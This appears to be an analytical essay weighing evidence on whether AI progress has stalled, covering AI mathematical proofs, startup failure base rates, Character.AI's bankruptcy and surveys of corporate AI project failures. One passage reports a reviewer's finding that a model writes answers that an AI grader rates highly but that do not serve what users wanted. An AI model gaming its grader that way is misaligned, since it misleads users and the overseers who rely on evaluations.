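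If a lab copies a rival's idea within months, the rival's lead disappears before the year is over, and the test gives a negative result even though the idea was right. The rule about pretraining on text also makes the test very hard for the neurosymbolic camp to pass, because the strongest neurosymbolic systems contain a language model. One of them, Tycho, scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July by having a language model delegate part of the work to a builder that writes and tests a small program simulating the game (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*). Marcus, who favors symbolic methods, and a lab that builds language models could both fairly claim this success.

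An experiment can show how much the language model and the new component each contribute better than a definition can. Researchers could measure how far performance falls when they remove the new component, and how far it falls when they replace the language model with an older one. If newer language models had stopped helping and all the gains came from the added components, the scaling paradigm would have stalled even though frontier AI was still advancing.

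The condition about comparable compute is also a problem, since some methods show their advantage only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A startup that tried it on a small model would probably see nothing worth pursuing. In the real case of RoboJEPA, anyone who had stopped below 10²² FLOP would have concluded that the method couldn't handle objects. Leading language models have had thousands of times that much compute. AMI's billion dollars is about an eighth of one percent of what five large technology companies plan to invest in 2026, so its failure to overtake them yet is weak evidence against its ideas. The big labs are best able to run a fair large-scale comparison, and if the new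 method won, they would put it in their next model.

Rough numbers show how much these problems matter. In almost any two-year period, some specialized system beats language models at something. If that happens in 95% of stalls and 95% of other periods, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence either way. Suppose a pass on the strict test would occur in 20% of stalls and 2% of other periods. The likelihood ratio would be 10, enough to raise a 5% probability of a stall to about 34%. A failure to pass would lower it only to about 4%, because language models can stall when no successor is ready or when the labs have already absorbed the successor. These percentages are guesses, but a pass should shift the probability more than a failure does for any reasonable choice.

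### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the biggest results in mathematics came from the language-model labs. Mathematics had looked like a field where other approaches might do better, because it has exact rules and a single false step can invalidate a proof. Marcus had also named reasoning among the weaknesses of large models in 2022.

On 26 October OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. People had found faster methods, but most computer scientists believed the worst cases would always need at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. The new algorithms need only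 $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm with no human input.

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge followed in November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked mathematics to 76,000. A shorter proof is easier for people to learn from, and shortening one by more than 99% takes a different skill from finding it.

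Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) describes two more results from December. Researchers at Google Research and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture, which says that any convex solid can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself. Claude produced a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem from 1979 about how hard it is to compute certain algebraic formulas.

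Results from three labs in quick succession are strong evidence that AI mathematical reasoning was not near a ceiling in 2025. They also make it hard to argue that language models had stalled in mathematics before that autumn. No purely symbolic prover or small recursive network produced a comparable result in those months.

These results are less decisive in the argument between language models and hybrids. Since the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a symbolic system, a skeptic could reasonably say that neurosymbolic AI has just had its best period yet. But the hybrid came from the labs that critics expected to fall behind, which had given their language models a symbolic tool. The combination is still improving, and that matters more for detecting a stall than which part deserves the credit.

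The models solve mathematical problems that people have posed, and nobody yet knows whether they can pose good ones themselves, according to Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences quoted by Nakanune.ru. ARC Prize plans to test a similar ability with ARC-AGI-4. Faisal says the benchmark will involve tasks that need new ideas and that ARC Prize hopes to launch it in early 2027.

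### Physical work, judgment and lasting memory

A model that writes mathematical proofs can make a million bad attempts for the price of the electricity, and a proof checker will reject them all, but a robot's failed attempts can do physical damage, such as breaking a glass. Robots also have far less data to learn from. RoboJEPA's training set, compiled from 23 public collections, contains 6,692 hours of robot activity with recorded actions, or about nine months of one robot working around the clock, while language models can draw on trillions of words.

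The proofs are therefore little evidence of whether language models will master physical work, and LeCun is right to treat the two separately. But the shortage of physical data also limits his own approach. If robots improve slowly over the next few years, that shortage may be the cause, and it would be a mistake to treat the slow progress as evidence of a limit specific to language models. World models would show a clear advantage in this domain if a robot built on one learned a household task from much less experience than a robot built on a language model, with both starting from the same recordings.

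The same model that excels at mathematics has trouble with work that is hard to grade. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing answers an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he saw was negative. This is a review of one model, not a measurement, but it fits the worry that training rewards whatever a computer can score.

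No other approach is ready to outperform language models at work that requires judgment, even though they are poor at it. Neither a Tiny Recursive Model nor a robot's world model can hold a conversation about what a client meant. Language models could stay poor at judgment for years without another approach overtaking them, so the absence of a breakthrough elsewhere is no reassurance about their progress on this kind of work.

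The critics' case remains most open on continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. GPT-6 Astra learned new games as it played them by keeping notes and its earlier reasoning, with its weights unchanged. Preserving its reasoning between moves raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. However, the notes only have to last for one game, so the result doesn't show whether the model would get better at new games after playing a hundred similar ones, as a person usually would.

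That would be easy to test. Researchers could give a language model 100 new games in a row, let it keep any notes it wrote, and compare its play on the last ten with that of a fresh copy that hadn't seen the first 90. If the experienced copy needed no fewer actions than the fresh one, but a rival system that updates its weights needed, say, 30% fewer than its own fresh copy, the rival would have an advantage in learning from experience. The games would have to be hard enough that a fresh copy couldn't play them almost perfectly, which by December 2026 rules out ARC-AGI-3.

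## How often startups fail, with and without AI

Most new businesses close within ten years, whatever they sell, so a wave of AI bankruptcies means little until we know how many to expect without any AI-specific problem. Bankruptcies are mainly evidence about the payoff claim, that AI does not earn back what companies spend on it. They could also be evidence of a stall if customers were leaving because the models had stopped improving. AI projects inside established companies need a separate base rate.

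### Ordinary businesses

Of the private US workplaces that opened in the year to March 2013, 79.6% survived their first year and 34.7% survived ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, 29.1% survived ten years.

First-year survival has barely changed in decades. Of the 569,419 workplaces that opened in March 1994, 79.6% were still open after one year and 18.0% after 23 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). These figures count establishments, which are usually single locations. QualityInfo's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* explains that a firm can have several establishments, but the difference matters little for a young startup with one office.

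A smooth curve through the one-year and ten-year figures for 2013 gives an estimate for the ages in between:

$$S(t) = e^{-0.228\,t^{0.666}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the share of businesses still open after $t$ years. The exponent on $t$ is below 1 because the risk of closing falls as a business gets older. The curve gives 51% at five years and 16% at 23 years, close to the 18.0% that the Bureau counted for the 1994 group, so the interpolation is probably good enough for a rough test.

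### Startups that seek venture capital

Carta, whose software records who owns shares in startups, has published two counts of companies that started in 2018. Walker (2025), in *4369 Startups Founded in 2018 Where Are They Now*, counted 61.9% of them as closed by January 2025. Carta's *The Startup Class of 2018 Where Are They Now* covered 3,067 companies, excluding biotech and pharmaceuticals, and put the share at 49%. Both counts treat some companies as closed because they never sold shares at a set price, so both may be somewhat too high. The official curve gives about 55% at the same age, between the two. Startups that seek venture capital seem to close about as often as restaurants and shops.

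People also cite much higher failure rates, mostly because they define failure differently. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School studied more than 2,000 American companies that raised venture capital between 2004 and 2010. About 30% to 40% of them lost all of their investors' money, about three quarters failed to return what investors had put in, and more than 95% missed their projections. A company that raises $20 million and sells for $5 million has failed to return its investors' money, but researchers who count only closures as failures would record it as an acquisition.

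The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured in companies or dollars. *The State of Consumer AI* (Bellomo and Waldock, 2026) reports that 16.1% of consumer AI companies fail at the seed stage, the first substantial round of investment, but that those companies raised 34.8% of the seed money. A few very large failed rounds account for most of the gap between those percentages. The typical failed round was only slightly bigger than the typical successful one ($3.9 million against $3.7 million). At Series B, usually two rounds later, 97.1% of companies survive.

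Failure rates also depend on the period they cover. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, writes in its *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) that 93% of startups "ultimately" close. That figure has no time limit, and it is not far above the 82% of ordinary workplaces from 1994 that had closed by 2017.

### Closures and failed fundraising since 2025

More venture-backed companies shut down in 2026 than in any earlier year on record, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in National Law Review's *Record Startup Shutdowns Reflect a Market That Is Moving Forward*. But the largest group of these companies started between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were near zero and before ChatGPT existed.

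AI companies made up 17.7% of SimpleClosure's closures in 2024, 15.9% in 2025 and 14.4% in the first half of 2026. The last figure comes from SimpleClosure's *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), which calls this the fewest AI closures in the company's history but later implies that the number has not fallen. Because of this inconsistency, only the share is usable, and it has problems too. Business software companies rose from 7.7% of closures in 2025 to 27.3% in the first half of 2026, a jump so large that SimpleClosure has probably changed how it sorts companies. Its clients also may not be typical of failed startups, since they chose to pay for an orderly shutdown.

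To turn a share of closures into a failure rate, we would also need to know how many AI startups of the same age were still operating. AI's share of venture money, 86% in the first half of 2026, can't substitute for that number because a few giant deals dominate it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round.

AI companies that closed through SimpleClosure had a median age of 2.30 years, against 3.78 for the others, but this doesn't show that AI startups are more likely to fail. Half of the AI companies had incorporated in 2024 or later, so none of that half could have been older than two and a half by June 2026. The gap would appear even if AI startups were just as likely to fail as other startups of their age.

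An increase in new firms also increases the number of closures. Americans filed a record 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a study by Bena, Bian and Giannetti that found about 20% more startup formation in industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI. If 12,000 firms start instead of 10,000 and a fifth of them close within a year, first-year closures rise from 2,000 to 2,400 even though the survival rate is the same. The paper also cites a study by Marchesi and Tang that found the additional firms were more likely to survive.

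A blog post by the software vendor CallSphere (2026) claims that 1,800 AI startups closed in the first quarter of 2026. I would leave this figure out of any calculation. The post cites SimpleClosure among its sources, but SimpleClosure's two reports don't contain the figure. The post also divides all the AI startups it believes closed in 2025 by the number launched in 2024, although some of those that closed must have launched earlier.

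Fundraising data allow a fairer comparison because Carta tracks groups of startups from the date of their seed round. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, found that 32.6% of companies with seed rounds in late 2019 raised their next major round, a Series A, within two years. No group with seed rounds since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. Raising money became harder, but the change began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and rising interest rates explain it well.

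More recent groups are doing better. Of the companies that raised seed money in the third quarter of 2024, 12.9% reached Series A within a year, the best result in three years, according to Walker's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*. These groups mix AI startups with others. SaaStr's *The State of Seed Today* puts the time between the two rounds at 1.9 years for AI startups and 2.1 for startups overall, but those figures include only companies that raised a Series A.

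Forced sales are harder to count. SimpleClosure cites PitchBook data showing that AI acquihires, in which a buyer mainly wants the staff, rose from 181 in 2024 to 322 in 2025, but only some of those sellers were in trouble, while others had received a good offer. Down rounds, in which a company sells shares at a lower price than before, are a clearer sign of distress. They fell to 11.4% of rounds on Carta in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *State of Private Markets* (2026). The available data through mid-2026 show no excess of failures among AI startups, though none of them compare AI startups with others of the same age and stage.

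### How many failures would be surprising

Suppose somebody picks 200 AI startups founded in 2023, using a fixed rule and without knowing how they have done, and counts how many have closed by their fifth birthdays. At the estimated official rate, each has a 49% chance of closing, so the expected number is 98. If the failures are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.49 \times 0.51} \approx 7.1$$

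A result more than two standard errors above the expected number would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. At five years, that means 113 failures or more. AI startups from 2023 won't all be five years old until the end of 2028, but the same calculation works at other ages.

| Age | Share closed | Expected failures out of 200 | Standard error | Surprising from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
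| 1 year | 20% | 40 | 5.7 | 52 |
| 3 years | 38% | 76 | 6.9 | 90 |
| 5 years | 49% | 98 | 7.1 | 113 |
| 10 years | 65% | 130 | 6.7 | 144 |

These thresholds are too low because they assume that startups fail independently. AI startups depend on the same investors and often on the same two or three model suppliers, so one credit squeeze or price rise can make many fail at once. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two startups' outcomes, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 199\rho}$. Even a correlation of 0.02 raises it from 7.1 to about 15.8 and moves the five-year threshold from 113 to 130.

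The choice of base rate matters about as much. Carta's two counts for 2018 startups would imply 99 or 124 failures out of 200 at about six and a half years, a difference of roughly 3.5 standard errors before allowing for correlation. A failure count that is ordinary by the higher rate could therefore look like a crisis by the lower one. The best protection is a control group of 200 other software startups of the same age that had raised similar amounts at the same stage. Interest rates would affect both groups, so most of their influence would cancel out.

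### Startups that better models replace

Even if AI startups do fail more often than other startups, progress in AI might be the reason. Many AI startups sell "wrappers", products that add an interface and some instructions to another company's model. SimpleClosure found in 2025 that wrapper companies were the most common kind of AI startup to close. They had attracted users early, but customers could switch easily, and the same abilities soon became widely available elsewhere.

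Suppose 80 of the 200 startups sell wrappers. At the normal rate, about 41 of them would survive five years. If a new generation of models can then do what half of those survivors' products do, another 20 close, and total failures rise from 98 to 118. That is above the simple threshold of 113, and all 20 extra failures happened because the models improved.

Several closures in 2026 fit this pattern. Relay, a startup that automated office workflows, closed in August after large platforms added similar features, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Кладовище ШІ*. The software company Notion closed its email app in September because users preferred to let AI agents handle their mail. The founder of Ollie, a privacy-focused assistant, wrote that the company "ultimately couldn't keep up" (quoted in Forristal's *The AI graveyard*).

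Older software companies face the same pressure. Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026) describes thousands of startups founded before ChatGPT that are still looking for a buyer, many with only superficial AI features. Even so, 421 startups on Carta were sold in the first half of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier. Buyers were paying for growth that came from AI, which suggests they thought the technology still worked.

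A stall would protect some wrappers from being replaced by the next model. It would hurt others by scaring off investors and leaving their products too unreliable to sell. Because a stall could have both effects, excess failures might appear in 50% of stalls and 40% of other periods. Those guesses give a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so an excess would raise a 5% probability of a stall to about 6%.

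Knowing what a failed startup's customers did next would help more than a larger sample. Researchers could ask each startup's main customers what they were using for the same job six months after the failure. If most had moved to a model company's own product, better models had probably displaced the startup. If most had gone back to doing the work without AI, the product had not been worth its price, which supports the payoff claim. That result would support a stall only if newer models also failed at the job.

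### Character.AI

A single famous bankruptcy is almost no evidence about whether AI progress has stalled. If 100 well-known AI startups each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If a stall doubled each company's risk, that chance would rise to nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1.006.

Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two former Google researchers had founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Families had sued over the deaths and self-harm of teenagers who used the service, and in early 2026 the company and Google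 agreed to settle several of those cases. Kentucky and Pennsylvania then sued. Pennsylvania alleged that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

These lawsuits concern the product's effects on its users, and they would have cost as much even if the next model had been twice as good. Another AI company, the voice generator Lovo, filed for bankruptcy in May, less than three weeks before a hearing in a case brought by voice actors (Whitford, 2026, *Lovo files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in US amid AI voice-cloning lawsuit*).

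Competition weakened Character.AI less visibly. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired back the founders. Without them, the company stopped developing its own models and switched to free ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That saved money, but any rival could use the same models. The service had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and about 12 million active users when it filed, though the two counts may use different definitions. Bellomo and Waldock note that consumer startups also compete with free chatbots from large labs, which can afford to subsidize hundreds of millions of users.

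Character.AI's accounts provide more evidence about the payoff claim. Court papers described in Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* put its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly from computing and AI staff. That is about 70 cents per user. At its subscription price of $9.99 a month, the company would have needed about 850,000 more paying customers to break even, or 7% of its users, even if serving them had cost nothing extra. Only about 5% of OpenAI's users pay, according to Bellomo and Waldock's figures.

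## How often corporate AI projects fail

An established company carries on when one of its AI projects fails, so outsiders rarely hear about the failure. Estimates of the failure rate therefore come mostly from surveys of managers and range from about 25% to 95%. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts as a failure.

In April 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) announced that AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations stall before they bring meaningful returns. This is different from a stall in AI progress, because a project can stall while the models keep improving.

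### The 95% figure

The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents. Estrada (2025) made it famous in a Fortune article on 18 August, reporting that about 5% of AI pilot programs (small trials before wider use) achieved rapid revenue growth. Other outlets turned this into "95% of AI pilots fail". Rob Wiblin, of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says the story contributed to a sell-off on the Nasdaq, and that at the time people could get the report only by filling in a request form.

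The number comes from a chart about custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for one task. Of the organizations surveyed, 60% had investigated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to use. So 80% had never run a pilot that could fail. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded, which makes the failure rate 75%.

That correction holds only if all three percentages are shares of the same group. Raynovich (2025) complains in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the report never makes clear whether they are. If the 5% were a share of the pilots, the headlines would have been right. Wiblin's reading is more natural because the percentages shrink from stage to stage, as shares of one group would, but we would need NANDA's data to be sure.

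The bar for success was also high. A tool had to produce a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and according to Wiblin it had to do so within six months. A tool that broke even or became profitable in its second year counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor quoted by Raynovich, points out that "unsuccessful" therefore did not mean "zero returns". The same chart shows 40% of organizations successfully using general-purpose models, and staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used AI for their work.

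Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5% comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organizations. With three successes out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. With three successes among only the ten or so organizations that had piloted a tool, the interval would run from 7% to 65%.

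The report was written by people working on AI agent systems, and it recommended those systems as the remedy. That is a good reason to distrust its interpretation, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. Raynovich counters with more than 130 published cases in which companies reported gains from AI, but a collection of successes can't show how often projects fail.

The NANDA figure roughly agrees with other surveys on the narrower claim that very few companies quickly earn a lot from AI. The consulting firm BCG also found in 2025 that 5% of companies were getting value from AI at scale. But the NANDA figure isn't a failure rate for pilots. It also describes tools running on models from 2024, so it was already out of date as evidence about the frontier when Gary Marcus cited it in December 2025.

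### RAND's 80%, S&P's 42% and Gartner's forecasts

The 80% figure appears in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, but ITPro correctly notes that RAND was citing other research. IP Carrier's *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) quotes the report's wording as "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the rate for IT projects without AI. RAND itself interviewed 65 AI experts about the causes of failure and did not measure the failure rate, so the 80% comes without a sample, a definition or a time window.

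S&P Global, a financial data company, documents its 42% figure much better. Its *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) draws on an online survey of 1,006 midlevel and senior IT and business staff in North America and Europe, conducted between 21 October and 25 November 2024. Respondents whose companies were testing or using AI estimated the percentage of AI proofs of concept, or early tests of whether an idea works, that their company abandoned before production. The average estimate was 46%, and 42% of companies abandoned most of their projects, up from 17% a year earlier.

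People have misreported this survey in several ways. Fortune (2025) wrote that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, but the 42% was a share of companies, and the question covered AI in general, including older kinds such as rule-based systems. CIO Dive (2025) wrote that failures had risen "this year compared to 2024", although S&P Global had compared late 2024 with late 2023. Sneider (2026) dates the survey to March 2025, which is a few months too late. Errors of a few months matter here because models improved so quickly in 2024 and 2025.

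Counting companies that pass a cutoff also makes the rise in abandonment look steeper than it was. If companies' abandonment rates follow a bell curve with an average of 46%, and 42% of companies abandoned more than half their projects, the standard deviation is about 20 points. With the same spread, 17% of companies would have abandoned more than half their projects when the average was about 31%. The average would then have risen by about half, while the share of companies above the cutoff more than doubled, from 17% to 42%.

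Abandoning a proof of concept is often sensible too, since the test is meant to show cheaply whether an idea works. The number of tests was growing quickly. The share of companies using generative AI rose from 41% to 60% that year, and S&P Global attributes much of the rise in failures to hasty adoption. Most companies still reported some benefit, and 76% said generative AI had helped with their revenue goals, down from 81%. But 46% reported no strong positive effect on any goal, which is probably the more worrying result for AI vendors.

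Gartner's numbers about abandoned projects are forecasts, not measurements. In 2024 it predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. According to APMdigest, Gartner expected the reasons to be poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Sneider lists two later forecasts, that companies would abandon 60% of AI projects that lack suitable data through 2026 and more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. A forecast of "at least 30%" is hard to get wrong, and Gartner sells advice to companies worried about such failures.

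In 2018 Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. People have repeated this prediction ever since as a finding that 85% of AI projects fail.

### The surveys of 2026

The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed companies about their use of AI for almost a decade. The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), is based on 1,719 responses from 97 countries, collected between 4 May and 8 June. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). About 6% were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its effect significant.

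Both results were essentially the same as those of Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), who reported 39% with some effect on EBIT. With samples of this size, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a fall of two points could easily be chance. AI use grew over the same period but hadn't yet brought more companies a visible gain in earnings. The share of organizations scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

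Individual workers were more positive, with 80% of respondents saying AI had made them more productive. Earnings are a less subjective measure than these personal impressions, but it is hard to tell how much of a company's earnings came from AI, and some respondents who reported no effect may not have known. McKinsey sells advice on introducing AI, so its account of what high performers do differently deserves some suspicion, but it has no obvious commercial reason to report a flat 37%.

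Gartner's October 2026 survey of 2,002 technology executives supports the same conclusion. Only 13% reported significant value from AI, and about one use case in five succeeded. A year earlier, Gartner's conference highlights (2025) reported that one in five AI projects had a measurable return. The two questions may not be identical, but nothing suggests that the success rate collapsed in between. The highlights also state that "CFOs report 95% of GenAI initiatives are failing", which looks like the NANDA figure again. Estrada's article had appeared in CFO Daily, a newsletter for chief financial officers.

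Government statistics show how many firms use AI but not whether they profit from it. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20.0% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8.0% in 2023. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks, found that the share using AI rose from under 4% in September 2023 to between 9% and 10% two years later. Late in 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of in "producing goods or services". The share then jumped to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording.

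McKinsey's comparable number is 89%. Over a third of its respondents work for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most businesses in the official statistics are small. The official surveys are more representative. If firms were giving up on AI, the American survey would show it fairly soon, because it covers the previous two weeks.

Surveys by software vendors are the weakest evidence. The vendor chooses the questions and the sample, and can leave a dull result unpublished. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 78% of organizations had AI projects that either failed or remained stuck in the pilot stage, with failures accounting for 35%. In ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026), Orgvue's chief executive concludes that failed AI deployments are "a workforce design problem". SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems,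 and Cloudera, which sells data platforms, have the same conflict of interest when they survey companies about obstacles to AI.

Orgvue's 78% also counts every organization with at least one unsuccessful project. If each organization ran five independent projects and each project had an 8% chance of failing, 35% of organizations would have at least one failure. If each project had a 26% chance of failing or getting stuck, the figure would be 78%. This kind of figure rises as companies try more projects, even if each project's chance of failure stays the same.

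### IT projects before language models

Companies reported poor results from IT projects long before they had language models. In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, surveyed 365 managers about 8,380 software projects for its first CHAOS report. Companies had cancelled 31.1% of the projects. Another 52.7% were late, over budget or missing features, and only 16.2% met all three targets. By 2020 Standish put the share of successes at 31%.

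These figures are heavily disputed. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) compared Standish's average cost overrun of 189% with other surveys, which mostly found 30% to 40%, and suspected that its sample included too many failed projects. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) object to how Standish defines success. It compares a project with its own forecast, so a manager who doubles every estimate will look successful, while an honest forecast will often lead to a project being counted as a failure. Standish's chairman replied that readers should treat its figures as opinion.

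Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, and Alexander Budzier used recorded costs instead. Their 2011 paper, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was only 27%, but one project in six ran over by 200% on average. If every project counts equally, the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average, so a typical IT project goes reasonably well when judged by cost alone.

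Flyvbjerg later applied a stricter standard to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. By that standard, the other 99.5% failed, including most of the projects that people consider worthwhile.

His figures also have critics. He measures overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to go ahead. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, writing about transport projects, argue that this counts later changes in scope as errors in the estimate. This baseline also affects the software figures, because customers often ask for more once work has begun. Public agencies made up 92% of the IT sample, though Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between them and private companies.

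Business intelligence software, which helps managers analyze company data, is perhaps the closest precedent. Intel Capital's *B(I)ack to the (AI) Future* reports that Gartner once estimated the software's failure rate at 60%, and that later commentary put it as high as 70% to 80%. These estimates are as loosely defined as the AI ones, but they show that estimates this high were common during a previous wave of software.

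Whether AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects, as RAND states, depends on how failure is defined. If 80% of AI projects fail, RAND's statement implies a 40% failure rate for other IT projects. In Standish's 1994 figures, the failure rate for IT projects is 31% if only cancelled projects count, and 84% if late and over-budget projects count too. An 80% failure rate for AI would be more than double the first figure but slightly below the second.

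### The same projects, several failure rates

Suppose companies start 100 AI projects in January. By December, they have cancelled 20, are still testing 30, and regularly use the other 50. Of those 50, 25 have met the target their managers set, and 5 have clearly raised profits.

The failure rate is 20% if only cancelled projects count as failures, 50% if a project must be in regular use to succeed, 75% if it must meet its target, and 95% if it must clearly raise profits within the year. Each figure is correct under its own definition. Counting again a year later would change the figures, because some of the 30 projects in testing would have gone into use and some of the 50 in use would have begun to raise profits.

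ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) shows the same effect. It found that 31% of AI use cases were in full production, half of initiatives achieved the expected efficiency gains, and one in four achieved the expected return on growth. The failure rate is therefore 69%, 50% or 75%, depending on which of these counts as success.

Two reports published ten weeks apart can seem to conflict because they measured success differently. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares NANDA's 95% failure figure with a Wharton report in which 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI. Wharton counted companies with any positive return, while NANDA counted custom tools with a marked effect on results. Both could be right, although managers who have spent a lot on AI have some reason to report a return.

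| What counts as failure | Rate | What the rate is a share of | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company sees no positive return | 25% | Companies | Wharton, 2025 |
| Company has had a project fail | 35% | Companies | Orgvue, 2026 |
| Company abandons most projects before production | 42% | Companies | S&P Global, late 2024 |
| Project abandoned before production | 46% | Proofs of concept at the average company | S&P Global, late 2024 |
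| Misses expected efficiency gain | 50% | Initiatives | ISG, 2025 |
| No reported effect on company earnings | 63% | Survey respondents | McKinsey, 2026 |
| Not in full production | 69% | Use cases | ISG, 2025 |
| Misses expected return on growth | 75% | Initiatives | ISG, 2025 |
| Company has had a project fail or get stuck | 78% | Companies | Orgvue, 2026 |
| No measurable return | About 80% | Projects | Gartner, 2025 |
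| Use case does not succeed | About 80% | Use cases | Gartner, October 2026 |
| Not defined | Over 80% | Projects | Estimates cited by RAND, 2024 |
| No significant value | 87% | Technology executives | Gartner, October 2026 |
| Pilot never reaches production | 88% | Pilots | Capgemini, 2023, as given by Fortune |
| AI contributes less than 5% of earnings, or no significant effect | 94% | Survey respondents | McKinsey, 2026 |
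| No marked and sustained gain from a custom tool | 95%, or 75% of those that ran a pilot | Organizations | NANDA, 2025 |
| *Before language models:* cancelled | 31% | Software projects | Standish, 1994 |
| Cancelled, late, over budget or incomplete | 84% | Software projects | Standish, 1994 |
| Cost overrun averaging 200% | 17% | IT projects | Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011 |
| Misses budget, schedule or benefits | 99.5% | Large projects of all kinds | Flyvbjerg, 2023 |

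Failure rates tend to be lowest when any benefit counts as success and highest when the benefit has to be large, quick and visible in the accounts. Figures from before language models follow the same pattern. So a high failure rate alone doesn't show that AI has stopped improving.

### A question worth repeating

A change in the failure rate could still be informative if the question stayed the same. For example, a survey could ask:

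> Of the AI projects your company started 12 to 24 months ago, how many are in regular use, how many are still in testing and how many has it cancelled? How many have a measured gain larger than their cost?

The age limits matter because a company that has just started many projects will have few finished ones. The question is also about past results, because people are bad at predicting AI's effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had done so.

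The survey should also cover the same firms each time. Suppose 100 experienced companies succeed with 40% of their projects. A year later they succeed with 45%, but 100 newcomers have joined them and succeed with only 25%. If all the companies run the same number of projects, the overall success rate has fallen to 35%, even though the experienced companies have improved. This may have happened in S&P Global's survey, because almost a third of the companies using generative AI in late 2024 must have started within the previous year.

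Asking the same firms also makes small changes easier to detect. If a share $b$ of them switches from yes to no and a share $c$ from no to yes, the standard error of the change is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

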